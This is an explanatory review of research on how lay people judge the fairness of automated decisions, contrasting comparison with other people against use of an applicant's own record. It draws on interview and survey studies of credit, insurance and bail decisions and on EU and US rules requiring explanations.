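# How lay people judge automated decisions: comparison with other people versus the applicant's own record

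## Automated decisions about people and how perceived fairness is measured

An automated decision about a person is one that a computer program makes, or largely settles, from data about that person. Banks use such programs to grant or refuse loans, insurers to set premiums, employers to sift candidates, and some courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The program usually predicts what the person will do from what other people have done. Many people call this unfair, yet some of them accept a prediction based on the person's own past conduct. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, found both reactions when they interviewed 19 people in a British city. One participant objected that the man in the story "isn't the same person" as the people the computer had compared him with. Another approved of refusing a loan to an applicant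 whose existing debts showed, in the participant's view, that the applicant could not repay. Whether the two reactions are consistent depends partly on how the programs work and partly on what the researchers asked.

### How a scoring system reaches a decision

Suppose a bank lends £5,000 at a time (the figures here are invented). It has records of 10,000 past borrowers, showing what each wrote on the application form, what their credit file showed at the time, and whether they repaid. A statistical program searches these records for differences between those who repaid and those who did not. If borrowers with two missed payments in the previous year defaulted three times as often as borrowers with none, the program gives missed payments a heavy negative weight. If people who had lived for years at one address defaulted slightly less often, it gives length of residence a small positive weight.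 Engineers call this stage training, and it produces a model, a formula that turns any applicant's data into a score.

When Nadia applies, the bank enters her income, her debts, her two missed payments and her fourteen months at her present address, and the formula calculates a 14 percent chance of default. This means that roughly 14 of every 100 past borrowers with that score failed to repay. The bank has already decided to refuse anyone above 10 percent, so it rejects her, possibly without anyone there reading her file. The 10 percent cutoff is a business choice, and a bank willing to take more risk would have lent to her on the same score.

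American law describes much the same procedure. Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule on equal access to credit, defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates an applicant "mechanically" from key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. To count as statistically sound, the system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period. The lender must also keep checking that the system still predicts creditworthiness, for example by looking at the delinquency rate in each score band. A lender may use a system that someone else built from several lenders' data, so the people compared need not be its own customers. It must then test the system on its own borrowers once it has enough of them.

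Nadia is the *decision subject*, the person the bank is deciding about. *Comparison with others* means predicting what a decision subject will do from what similar people did. Her *own record* is what she has done, which here means the two missed payments. The score uses both, because data on other borrowers determines how much her missed payments count.

In an *individualised judgement*, a loan officer would examine Nadia's particular case, including facts that no standard form records, and might learn that she missed the payments because her employer paid her late. This is different from a "judgmental system" under Regulation B, which the CFPB defines as any way of evaluating applicants other than a statistically sound scoring system. An officer who rejects everybody with a missed payment, without asking any questions, is using a judgmental system but not making individualised judgements.

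### Conduct and other personal data

Much of the information a bank or insurer holds about a person, such as age, sex and address, does not record anything the person did. People can easily confuse it with a record of behaviour, because both describe the applicant.

In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the claimant, CK, could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had scored her as a poor risk. The firm told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. An expert appointed by the Austrian court said the firm should disclose data including her date of birth, address and sex. These details describe CK but don't show how she has handled money, so a person who thinks it fair to judge her on her own record has no reason yet to think this score fair.

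Other items are harder to classify. In a scenario by Binns and colleagues, a car insurer denies its cheapest premium to a driver called Sarah. She is 35, has driven for 17 years, covers 800 miles a month, breaks the speed limit about once every two months, does a fifth of her driving at night and has had one accident. Speeding is conduct, unlike her age. The accident is part of her history, but the scenario says it was not her fault. Driving at night is something she does, but a nurse on late shifts has little choice about it. Someone who finds Sarah's premium unfair might be objecting to the use of any of these details, or to the insurer's use of other drivers' accidents to price her policy, and researchers cannot tell which from a single rating of the whole scenario.

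US law also restricts which personal data lenders may score, but its restrictions come from discrimination law and do not limit lenders to an applicant's conduct. According to the CFPB, a sound scoring system may use age, provided that it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over, but may not use race, sex or marital status. Lenders may also score how long someone has lived at an address, which is hardly conduct in the sense that a missed payment is.

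### How researchers measure perceived fairness

Researchers usually measure perceived fairness with vignettes, short invented stories about a decision that participants read and then judge. Binns and colleagues used five situations: a loan, a promotion, a car insurance premium, an overbooked flight from which the airline moves some passengers, and a bank account frozen on suspicion of money laundering. They made every story end badly for the person in it because people mostly ask for explanations after bad news, and because earlier work had found that people care more about procedure then. Most stories came with an explanation in one of four styles, such as describing a similar past customer or stating what change in the person's data would have reversed the result.

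Participants then rated their agreement with a set of statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The statements came from research on how employees and citizens react to decisions by human superiors and officials. Researchers in that field distinguish several kinds of perceived justice.

*Procedural justice* is the perceived fairness of how the decider reached the decision, such as whether the bank considered the right things about Nadia and handled them properly. Participants rated whether the factors were appropriate and whether the process was fair. *Distributive justice* is the perceived fairness of the outcome, including whether the person deserved it. Participants rated whether the individual "deserved this outcome given their circumstances or behaviour". This wording is unfortunate for the question of own record because it combines circumstances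 and behaviour in one item. *Informational justice* concerns whether the explanation was candid, thorough and suited to the person who received it. Participants rated only whether they understood the process, which is narrower because a misleading explanation can also leave people feeling that they understand.

*Interactional justice* is whether the decider treats the person with dignity and respect. Binns and colleagues left it out of the ratings because, in early trials with a fictional applicant and a computer as the decider, people could not make sense of questions such as whether they had been able to express their views. The study therefore records the complaint that scoring is demeaning only in participants' spoken comments. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, define interactional justice more broadly, to include adequate explanation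 as well as respectful treatment.

Participants may not keep these kinds of justice apart. In the trials, people tended to use every statement to say whether they agreed with the decision, so Binns and colleagues put "I agree with the decision" at the top of the list to capture that reaction separately. Ratings of fair process and deserved outcome still correlated at 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a 2001 meta-analysis of 45 studies of decisions in various organisations and institutions, the correlation was 0.48. The researchers considered their correlations broadly in line with the older findings on human decisions. Another possible explanation is that many participants formed one overall impression and rated every statement to match it.

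Ratings do not record people's reasons, so the 19 interviewees also thought aloud as they worked through 15 cases each. Three researchers independently labelled the themes in the transcripts and then agreed on a common set. Open answers like these provide the clearest statements of the objection to comparison with others. They show that some people hold a view and how they express it, but not how common it is, especially when the sample is 19 volunteers, average age 29, from an affluent university city.

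The researchers collected quantitative data in two online studies. The first had a between-subjects design, in which each person sees one version and the researchers compare groups. They divided 325 people into five groups of 65, and each group read 12 cases, either all with the same style of explanation or all with none. The second had a within-subjects design, in which each person sees several versions. Another 65 people read about an applicant whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each with a different style of explanation.

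Binns and colleagues found clear differences between explanation styles in the within-subjects study but very few in the between-subjects one. Participants who see four explanations side by side notice contrasts that an applicant with one letter would miss, and they may also guess what the study is about. Those who see the same style twelve times may stop reading it. Binns and colleagues point out that people encounter both single and multiple explanations in real life, since someone shopping for credit may well receive several refusals.

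No vignette design can put participants through a real decision. Nobody in these studies lost a loan, and nobody could appeal or ask for a human review, as a real applicant might. The online participants all lived in the UK, and nearly twice as many were women as men. There is less research elsewhere. In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) found existing work heavily Western, so they gave Bangladeshi students scenarios about ride-sharing, beauty filters and other everyday services.

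### Perceived fairness, fairness, and fairness metrics

If most respondents call Nadia's refusal unfair, that is a descriptive finding about the respondents. The claim that the bank treated her unfairly is normative and needs a separate argument.

A decision can seem less fair or more fair than it is. Lindermayr and colleagues hypothesise that people judge a system mainly against their own picture of how it works, which is often incomplete or wrong. Someone might object, for example, because they imagine that the bank matched Nadia with one particular defaulter, which it did not do. Binns and colleagues warn that a style of explanation might raise fairness ratings by playing on cognitive biases, without making the decision any fairer. Findings about perceived fairness are still useful, because people may refuse to trust or accept a system they think unjust, whatever its merits, and the reasons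 they give can be tested like anyone else's.

Engineers also use "fairness" to describe statistical properties of a large batch of decisions. *Demographic parity* holds when, for example, a bank approves the same share of women as of men. *Equalized odds* holds when the bank approves the same share of women as of men among applicants who would repay, and the same share among those who would default. An applicant cannot check either from a single decision letter. Neither measure addresses the complaint about comparison with others, because a bank could satisfy either while predicting every applicant's behaviour from other people's defaults.

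Lindermayr and colleagues see a similarity between demographic parity and distributive justice, since both require that group membership not change a person's outcome. The similarity seems weak for the statement that Binns and colleagues used, which concerns what one individual deserved. Lindermayr and colleagues also argue that a system can meet its formal criteria and still seem unjust to people. That is plausible, but their paper describes an unfinished framework and reports no data of its own.

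### Why deciders must give reasons

Much of this research is about explanations because the law requires them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

CK's case, C-203/22, settled much of what that phrase requires. Dun & Bradstreet had resisted disclosure, citing trade secrecy. The information it did give her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although its actual profile had marked her as unable to afford €10 a month. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed account of every computational step would meet this requirement, because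 neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

According to the Court, the purpose is to let people state their point of view and contest the decision. When a firm automates a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the GDPR adds a right to human intervention, which comes closer to individualised judgement than any explanation does. The regulation may change. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states have agreed on a negotiating position for a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws.

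In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons be factors the lender actually scored, and advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. It must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how a car's age relates to repaying a debt.

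The CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on how this duty applies to complex algorithms in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty itself is in Regulation B. *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), by the law firm Bradley, lists the main changes to that rule, which mostly concern discrimination claims and special lending programmes and do not concern this duty.

Under one method that the CFPB accepts for choosing the reasons, the lender works out the average points on each factor for applicants who only just passed, then reports the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. Nadia's letter might give "missed payments" as the reason. This describes her own record, but the lender would have chosen it by comparing her with other applicants.

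## Objections to being compared with other people

Nadia's refusal letter mentions her missed payments but not the other borrowers whose records determined how much those payments counted. An applicant who gets such a letter may never notice that the bank compared her with anyone. Binns and colleagues wrote explanations in four styles, only some of which mention other customers. Their story about Sarah, the driver who did not get the cheapest insurance premium, shows how the styles differ.

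### Four explanations of one premium

An *input influence explanation* shows how strongly each factor affected the prediction. In Sarah's case, her age and years of driving greatly lowered her predicted chance of an accident, and her record on speed limits lowered it slightly. Her monthly mileage raised it, and her night driving raised it more. A *sensitivity explanation* identifies which change in the person's own data would have reversed the decision. Sarah would have qualified if she had done 10 percent or less of her driving at night, or averaged 700 miles a month or less instead of 800.

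Other drivers appear only in the remaining two styles. A *case-based explanation* describes what happened to one or more similar people in the past. Sarah's insurer described Claire, a previous customer aged 38 with 18 years' experience, who drove 850 miles a month, occasionally broke the speed limit and made a quarter of her trips at night. Claire had one accident in the following year. A *demographic explanation* gives statistics about groups the person belongs to. In Sarah's example, 29 percent of female drivers had qualified for the cheapest premium, along with 35 percent of drivers with 17 years' experience and 15 percent of drivers who had been in one accident that was not their fault.

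These percentages show how often the insurer gave its cheapest premium to people who share one trait with Sarah, but not how often those people crash. Only the story about Claire includes what another driver later did.

Before seeing any explanation, every participant who read about Sarah also read that the computer based its predictions on data about thousands of other drivers. Every explanation style in the experiment therefore concerned a system that compares people. Sarah's 10 percent limit on night driving came from other people's accidents just as much as the warning about Claire did, and the styles differ only in how much of this the insurer reveals.

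Claire's case is also poor evidence. The insurer mentions "thousands of similar cases" but does not say how many of those drivers had accidents, or whether Claire caused hers. If 5 in every 100 drivers like Sarah crash in a given year, an insurer can always find one like Claire, but it could just as truthfully have described one of the other 95. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves so that the quirks of a real model would not complicate the results. They put the explanations in dialog boxes after people mostly ignored them in early trials.

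### What the interviewees objected to

Participants in the interviews made several complaints that sound alike but would need different remedies. The best known came from a participant identified as MP, who thought it "perhaps" unfair to judge a man by comparing him with other people, since he is not the same person as any of them. Another participant, UT, complained that the computer was reducing a human being to a percentage and ignoring the man's ability and success; the paper takes its title from this complaint. A third, WP, said that a lender should look at an applicant's ability to repay, not at the characteristics of people who failed to repay.

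Read literally, MP's objection applies to any prediction drawn from other people's behaviour, and no amount of extra data would resolve it. UT and WP seem to want only better information about the applicant. But a lender cannot observe next year's ability to repay, so it has to estimate it from something it can observe today, and WP did not say what the lender should use.

Others worried about the number of cases. One participant, VI, did not know how many previous customers the company had relied on. MP, reading about a refused promotion, assumed that the computer must have used data on more people than just John, a previous employee. Neither remark is an objection to statistical prediction itself. A company could satisfy VI by saying that it had used 10,000 customers, but a larger number would not satisfy someone who objects that the applicant is a different person.

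MP also complained that the explanations looked like "random stats, not reasons". This is an understandable complaint about the demographic figures. It may be accurate that 29 percent of women qualified for the cheapest premium, but Sarah cannot learn from that what is wrong with her driving. Even an explanation that lists the relevant factors can fail in this way. A participant called OR said that she understood each point but could not see how the points fitted together. She needed to know how the factors combined, which a larger sample would not show.

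The remaining complaint was that other factors may have affected the earlier person's outcome. MP pointed out that Joel's poor performance after a promotion did not mean Jing would also perform badly, because something else might have affected Joel. UT similarly suggested that John, a borrower who had failed to repay, might have become terminally ill. Binns and colleagues take these remarks to mean that an applicant may have extenuating circumstances, but in both examples the circumstances would be the earlier person's. UT is questioning whether John's default is good evidence about anybody else, rather than asking a lender to excuse the applicant's own missed payments.

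Many participants criticized the choice of data. One wanted the lender to consider the applicant's credit score. VI accepted that existing debts were relevant but thought the computer had given them too much weight. BF objected to the use of gender because nobody chooses it. DR suggested asking a few more questions, which might show that the applicant was a safe customer, or making the algorithm more complicated. A more complicated algorithm would still compare the applicant with other people, so it would not address MP's objection.

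MP did not apply that objection consistently either. When a lender refused a man a £5,000 loan and explained that he would have been approved with £2,000 more income or a smaller request, MP called the refusal fair and praised the lender for giving him alternatives. That lender's computer also relied on data about past customers. MP may have accepted the comparison because the explanation did not mention it, or because the advice mattered more to MP.

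### Participants who accepted the comparison

Some interviewees did not object to prediction from other people's behaviour. PC said that a computer does what it is supposed to do, and that the result could be called "statistically fair" as long as its inferences are accurate. PC also understood why an insurer would deny a young man cheap cover, since young men have more accidents. That decision clearly compares the driver with other people, and it relies on traits he did not choose.

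PC did not think accuracy was all that mattered, however. In another case, PC doubted that a woman deserved her outcome because she had made no poor decisions that led to it. WP similarly said that a man deserved the result by the computer model's standards, but that a court would have to admit it did not know his circumstances. DR thought one decision was not fair at all but was understandable from the company's point of view. These participants judged whether a prediction was sound separately from whether the person deserved the resulting outcome.

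There is much less evidence that people prefer prediction from a person's own record. The researchers write that "some participants" were more comfortable with it, but they quote only one, called AS. AS, who approved of refusing a loan to the applicant with existing debts, also thought that a driver with many accidents deserved expensive insurance unless the accidents were pure bad luck. AS thought that a driver who breaks the speed limit has shown that she does not meet the standard for the cheapest premium.

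In the printed remarks, AS does not object to comparison with others, and MP, UT and BF do not approve of a decision because of someone's past conduct. The interviews therefore do not establish that the same people hold both views. They suggest that the combination is worth looking for, which researchers can do better by surveying large samples directly about the use of past conduct.

### How participants rated the four styles

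The online studies tested whether the style of explanation changes people's ratings. The researchers dropped the story about the overbooked flight from these studies because almost all the interviewees had judged it very unfair, so no explanation could have made much difference. In the between-subjects study, each group of 65 people saw one style or none. The clearest differences between styles were in the loan stories, in ratings of whether the process was fair (p = 0.046) and whether the factors were appropriate (p = 0.001).

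A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if style had no effect, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant. With four kinds of story and several statements to rate, a single value of 0.046 could easily be due to chance, though the other result is harder to dismiss. The styles did not differ reliably on the remaining measures.

The within-subjects study gave clearer results. Its 65 participants read only loan and insurance cases, because the researchers could not think of a realistic reason for someone to receive four explanations for one promotion or one frozen account.

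| What participants rated | Loan cases | Insurance cases |
|---|---|---|
| The process was fair | p < 0.001 | p = 0.004 |
| The factors were appropriate | p = 0.02 | p = 0.0003 |
| The person deserved the outcome | p = 0.0001 | no significant difference reported |

After reading case-based explanations, which described another person's similar case, participants rated the factors as less appropriate and the process as less fair than after reading the other styles. In the loan cases, they also thought the outcome was less deserved. These differences were most consistent in comparison with sensitivity explanations and appeared only occasionally in comparison with the other two styles.

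The between-subjects study may have found so little because participants got bored with a style repeated twelve times. The researchers also suggest that people may have firm views about which facts a company should use. All the groups saw the same list of facts about Sarah, so a participant who thinks night driving is a proper basis for a premium might rate the decision the same way whatever the insurer says afterwards. The within-subjects result may be an effect of seeing the styles side by side. A story about Claire might have seemed adequate on its own, but it looks especially unhelpful next to a letter that tells the applicant exactly how to qualify.

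### A test with a real model

In an experiment published in 2019, more than 160 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged a model that predicted whether defendants would commit another crime. A working system generated four types of explanation automatically, so the researchers could not pick a comparison that happened to be persuasive.

Participants considered some types of explanation inherently less fair, while other types increased their confidence that the algorithm was fair. The type of explanation can therefore affect fairness ratings even when nobody writes the explanations by hand.

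People who don't object to comparison can also give a low rating because the past cases contradict the decision. A model fits a general formula to everyone in its records, and the formula may be wrong about a particular combination of age, charge and previous offences. For example, it might predict that a man will reoffend even though seven of the ten past defendants who match him exactly did not. A case-based explanation that accurately reported those ten cases would be evidence against the decision it was meant to explain.

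Someone who calls that decision unfair is using the ten matching defendants to criticise the model, not objecting to comparison with other people. A low rating may mean that the explanation succeeded in exposing a bad prediction. The researchers found that different styles of explanation were better at exposing different faults, including faults that run through a whole model and faults that appear only in its treatment of a particular case. Participants' existing opinions about the use of algorithms also affected how they reacted to each style.

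### Thin evidence, missing reasons and nothing to act on

Demographic explanations did better than case-based ones, although both bring in other people, so the ratings do not clearly support the idea that people object to comparison with others as such. The test is imperfect, because Sarah's demographic figures describe how the insurer treated other drivers, not how those drivers behaved. She might even find the figures reassuring, since between 65 and 85 percent of the drivers in each group failed to get the cheapest premium, so the insurer had not singled her out.

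A lack of evidence could explain the difference between these two styles. Percentages suggest a large number of drivers, whereas Claire is one person. VI's question about how many customers the company had relied on fits this explanation. If it is right, an insurer could improve the case-based style by reporting what happened to 2,000 drivers like Sarah.

This explains less well why sensitivity explanations did better than case-based ones, because sensitivity explanations contain no evidence about drivers at all. They do suggest changes a customer could make. Sarah can try to drive less at night, whereas a comparison with another driver, Claire, gives her nothing to act on. Interviewees cared about this, and PC complained that being told that 1.5 percent of women had had their accounts frozen gave a customer no information to use. Participants thought an outcome undeserved when the suggested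 change was unrealistic, which suggests that sensitivity explanations would lose their advantage if the change Sarah needed was to be ten years older. One participant, CS, saw a drawback in such advice, since people who know how the algorithm works may try to game it.

The lack of anything to act on cannot fully explain the case-based style's poor ratings, because demographic explanations have the same defect and were still rated less poorly than the explanation about Claire. Binns and colleagues add that the explanations differed in length and format, which may have affected the ratings. Participants might also dislike an insurer that discusses Claire's driving with a stranger.

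*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support to the complaint about missing reasons. The study asked 85 people about a hospital program that detects cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of "Race A" was right 88 percent of the time, and a model trained only on patients of "Race B" was right 78 percent. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems: one that was 88 percent accurate for both groups, one that was 83 percent accurate for both, and one that kept the original 88 and 78 percent.

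Participants preferred a system that treated both groups equally well when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often judged it fairer to keep the difference. Tong and colleagues conclude that people judge a disparity partly by what they believe caused it. That would help explain why MP wanted reasons, because a statistic about other borrowers does not by itself show the cause.

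The support is limited because these ratings concern accuracy for whole groups, not the refusal of an individual. Many participants came from an engineering department's mailing lists and LinkedIn groups about data science, so the sample was not typical of lay people. The paper is also unclear on the most relevant point. According to its abstract, participants were especially willing to keep a difference that matched an imbalance in the training data, but according to its introduction, they found differences less acceptable when they attributed them to imbalanced data.

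A better test, which none of the experiments described here ran, would vary one thing at a time. Some participants would read that Claire had an accident, some that 340 of 2,000 similar drivers did, and some that the decision was based on Sarah's own driving over the past three years. Half of each group would also receive advice on how to qualify. If people still rated the explanation about the 2,000 drivers well below the one about Sarah's own record, with the advice held constant, that would be good evidence that they object to comparison itself.

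### Comparing outcomes with a peer's

People also compare themselves with others in another way, which is easy to confuse with the one MP disliked. Suppose Sarah learns that a colleague with the same mileage, experience and habits pays the lowest premium. She may well call that unfair. Sarah is then using her colleague as a benchmark for how the insurer ought to treat her, not as evidence of how she will drive.

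Someone can object to predictive comparison and still insist on this kind, but the two positions are in tension. Sarah's complaint holds only if she and her colleague are alike in the respects that matter. If she has already argued that she is a different person from Claire, whose mileage and experience were also close to hers, the insurer can reply that she is a different person from her colleague too.

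According to equity theory in psychology, people judge an outcome by whether the ratio of what they put in to what they get out matches other people's. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) includes a similar comparison in a survey question about whether everyone with a similar criminal record has the same chance of bail in the respondent's country. The wording presupposes that a defendant's own record is a proper basis for the decision, so respondents judge only whether courts apply it equally.

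Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, observed such comparisons among 71 participants who divided snacks in groups of two to seven. The stakes were small but real, because participants could keep the snacks. Each person told a program how much they valued each item, and the program allocated the items and showed everyone the result. When only two people are dividing the items, the program guarantees that neither would prefer the other's share.

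On a seven-point scale, participants at first rated the fairness of their own share at 5.38 on average and the group's result at 4.79. Some were unhappy because they had received fewer items than others, although the program was dividing the items by value, not by number. Others said they could not judge the rest of the group's shares without knowing what those people had wanted, so showing people a peer's outcome is not much use unless they can also see the peer's inputs.

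Charpentier (2025), in *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, turns this kind of comparison into a mathematical model. Each person looks at the people they know and works out the average approval rate among them. They perceive the decision as fair if that average is no higher than their own result:

average approval among contacts ≤ own approval

In a yes-or-no decision where approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, an approved applicant always perceives the decision as fair, because the average among their contacts cannot exceed 1. A refused applicant perceives it as fair only if all their contacts were refused too. Charpentier shows that a bank can approve the same share of two groups and still leave them with different perceptions of fairness, because people mostly know others like themselves and well-connected people appear in many circles. If well-connected people are also approved more often,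 applicants will tend to overestimate how often others are approved.

As the circle of contacts grows to include the whole population, only approved applicants perceive the decision as fair, so the share of a group that perceives fairness equals the share that the bank approved. This follows from the model's definition and is not a finding about people, since the paper reports no experiment with participants. The model also ignores what equity theory calls inputs, such as payment history, so Nadia would count a friend's approval against the bank even if the friend had never missed a payment.

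In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told Mechanical Turk workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to tasks that often pay better. They then randomly told each worker that they had passed or failed. Workers who passed rated the algorithm as fairer than those who failed did. Passing had a larger effect on ratings than learning that the algorithm's error rates were similar across demographic groups, though the effect of passing was weaker among workers with more years of education.

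The ratings of Sarah's case came from people reading about a stranger's bad news, and real customers might react differently. A customer who qualified for the cheapest premium might be quite content to be compared with a careful driver called Claire, and any complaints from a customer who did not qualify would be partly about the price.

### Later experiments on explanations

In an experiment published in 2022, participants read about a hiring tool that recommended or rejected a job candidate, and each saw one style of explanation. The researchers tested the four familiar styles and a fifth, in which the company said that authorised experts had checked the system for bias. The explanations helped participants understand the result, some more than others, but perceived fairness depended mainly on the outcome.

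The case-based explanation in that experiment described a similar candidate who had received the same recommendation, but not how that candidate performed in the job, whereas the Claire example described what a similar driver went on to do. A statement that the company treated someone else the same way may reassure a candidate that the tool is consistent, so ratings of one kind of "case-based" explanation are weak evidence about the other.

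The early preference for sensitivity explanations did not appear in every later study. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), people used a system that predicts the outcome of a business process. They were least satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which, like sensitivity explanations, describe a change that would have altered the prediction. These scored a fifth to a quarter of a point below explanations that ranked the factors by importance, and participants found them slightly harder to understand. None of the styles significantly changed participants' confidence in their own decisions.

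This does not contradict the earlier result, because the participants were using the predictions rather than imagining themselves subject to them. Sarah wants to know how to get a cheaper premium, while someone managing a process may want to know what is driving the forecast and have less use for a list of ways it might have been different. Another difference is that the researchers measured satisfaction rather than fairness.

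Reasons specific to the person do seem to help. In their review of earlier work, Rasel and colleagues describe a study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair when they received clear, individualised reasons for it. This finding fits the complaint about "random stats", but it does not show that people reject comparison with others, because a lender may have chosen the individualised reason by comparing the applicant with other people, as in Nadia's letter.

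Meyer, Kim and Albarghouthi (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, studied a different weakness of statistical prediction. Engineers can often build several models from the same records that are equally accurate overall but produce different results for some individuals, so that Nadia would get a loan under one model and be refused under another. Survey respondents thought this made the outcomes less fair, but they did not think it made using a model less appropriate. They strongly opposed both easy solutions, picking one model and ignoring the rest or deciding at random.

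One participant in the 2018 interviews suggested that a completely random decision might be the fairest of all. Few respondents to the later survey, who disliked randomness, seem to have shared that view. They were also troubled by arbitrariness in the result, but did not treat it as a reason to give up on models. This is a milder position than the objection that an applicant is not the same person as anyone else.

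Explanations can also change how decision-makers behave. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 non-experts decide whether to grant parole. Participants decided some cases alone, some with a computer's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a graphic that showed how biased the computer might be towards an ethnic group. With the graphic, their decisions showed less bias by ethnicity and sex than when they decided alone. The improvement over recommendations without the graphic was marginal, and the bias figures came from a random number generator, not a real model.

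That experiment measured how fairly people decided, not whether a defendant would have found the decision fair. Daish and colleagues also point out that researchers have no standard way of measuring perceived fairness, which makes it difficult to generalise even between studies of the same thing. This problem is especially serious in research on explanation styles, because the comparisons themselves change from one experiment to the next.

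Researchers also know little about what participants think the computer is doing. Lindermayr and colleagues found little research on the fairness aspects of people's mental models of such systems, so nobody knows how many of the participants who disliked the story about Claire thought that she alone had determined Sarah's premium.

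## Judging future behaviour from past conduct

AS, who approved of refusing the loan, was only one interviewee, and larger surveys give a better idea of how many people accept predictions from past conduct. Most of these surveys are about criminal courts. The researchers usually list facts about a defendant and ask which ones a computer should be allowed to use.

### Ten inputs to a bail program

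Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release before trial. They then read about ten kinds of information the program uses, each with a sample question from its questionnaire, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that using each kind was fair.

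The respondents included 380 people from a panel that roughly matched the US census and 196 experienced Mechanical Turk workers. The table gives the Mechanical Turk workers' ratings. Panel members ranked the inputs in a similar order but agreed less with one another.

| Information about the defendant | Sample question | Average rating | Share who called it fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Type of offence | 6.38 | 95% |
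| Own criminal history | Number of parole violations | 6.37 | 94% |
| Substance abuse | Hard drug use as a juvenile | 4.84 | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | Trouble paying bills | 4.49 | 62% |
| Personality | Ability to "sweet talk" people | 3.87 | 46% |
| Criminal attitudes | Whether a hungry person has a right to steal | 3.63 | 40% |
| Neighbourhood safety | Amount of local crime | 3.14 | 30% |
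| Criminal history of family and friends | Number of friends with an arrest | 2.78 | 26% |
| Social life and free time | Feeling left out | 2.70 | 23% |
| Education and school behaviour | Usual grades in high school | 2.70 | 21% |

Almost everyone accepted the use of the defendant's own criminal history, but only about a quarter accepted the use of family and friends' criminal history. This gap of 3.6 points is good evidence that people separate what a defendant did from what other people did. It does not show that they would reject comparison with others, because a friend's arrest is still a fact about who the defendant associates with, and respondents read nothing about the strangers whose outcomes determine how much each fact counts.

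Respondents evidently did not consider a fact fair to use just because it came from the defendant's own record. School grades and behaviour are as much a part of that record as parole violations, yet 71 percent thought them unfair to use, slightly more than the 67 percent who objected to the crimes of family and friends. Nor did approval depend simply on whether misconduct had been proven, because the current charge, which no court has yet tested, scored highest of all.

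### Relevance, choice and cause

To find out why respondents considered some inputs fairer than others, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues listed eight properties that an input might have. Respondents rated how far each input had each property, and the researchers calculated how these ratings related to the respondents' judgements of fairness.

| Statement that respondents rated | Change in the odds of calling the input fair, per extra point of agreement |
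|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| It can cause the defendant to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| The court can assess it reliably | × 1.27 |
| A person can change it by making a choice | × 1.18 |
| It is private | × 0.95 |
| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |
| Using it can harm legally protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| Membership of a protected group can cause it | × 1.03 (not significant) |

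Suppose a respondent has a 50 percent chance of calling an input fair. If she rated it one point higher on relevance and changed none of her other answers, the model's predicted chance would rise to 71 percent. If she instead rated it one point higher on choice, the predicted chance would rise only to 54 percent.

A simple formula correctly predicted about 88 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers' fairness judgements from the eight ratings alone. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people weigh these considerations similarly and disagree mainly about the facts, especially about what causes what. Their inference assumes that people first decide whether something is relevant and only then whether it is fair to use, which is not obvious.

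Albach's master's thesis, *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (2021), examined that assumption by repeating the bail survey and extending it to loans, insurance, unemployment aid, hospital care and child protection, with 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers in all. In most of these settings, the relevance rating alone predicted fairness judgements better than the other seven ratings combined. Albach saw two possible reasons. Respondents might have used "relevant" as another word for "fair", in which case the finding explains very little, or they might have meant that the information would make decisions more accurate.

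Albach therefore ran the survey again, replacing the statement about relevance with one about accuracy. Predictions became somewhat worse in every setting except hospital care, so some people had probably meant "fair" when they rated relevance. But in most settings the accuracy rating alone still predicted better than all the other ratings combined. This pattern did not hold when Albach left out white respondents in the hospital survey and men in the insurance survey, so it may not apply to everyone.

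If accuracy matters this much, respondents may have rejected school grades because they doubted that grades predict behaviour on bail. If a court then found that school misconduct was highly predictive, many of the 71 percent might change their minds, but not those who object in principle to holding someone's schooldays against them.

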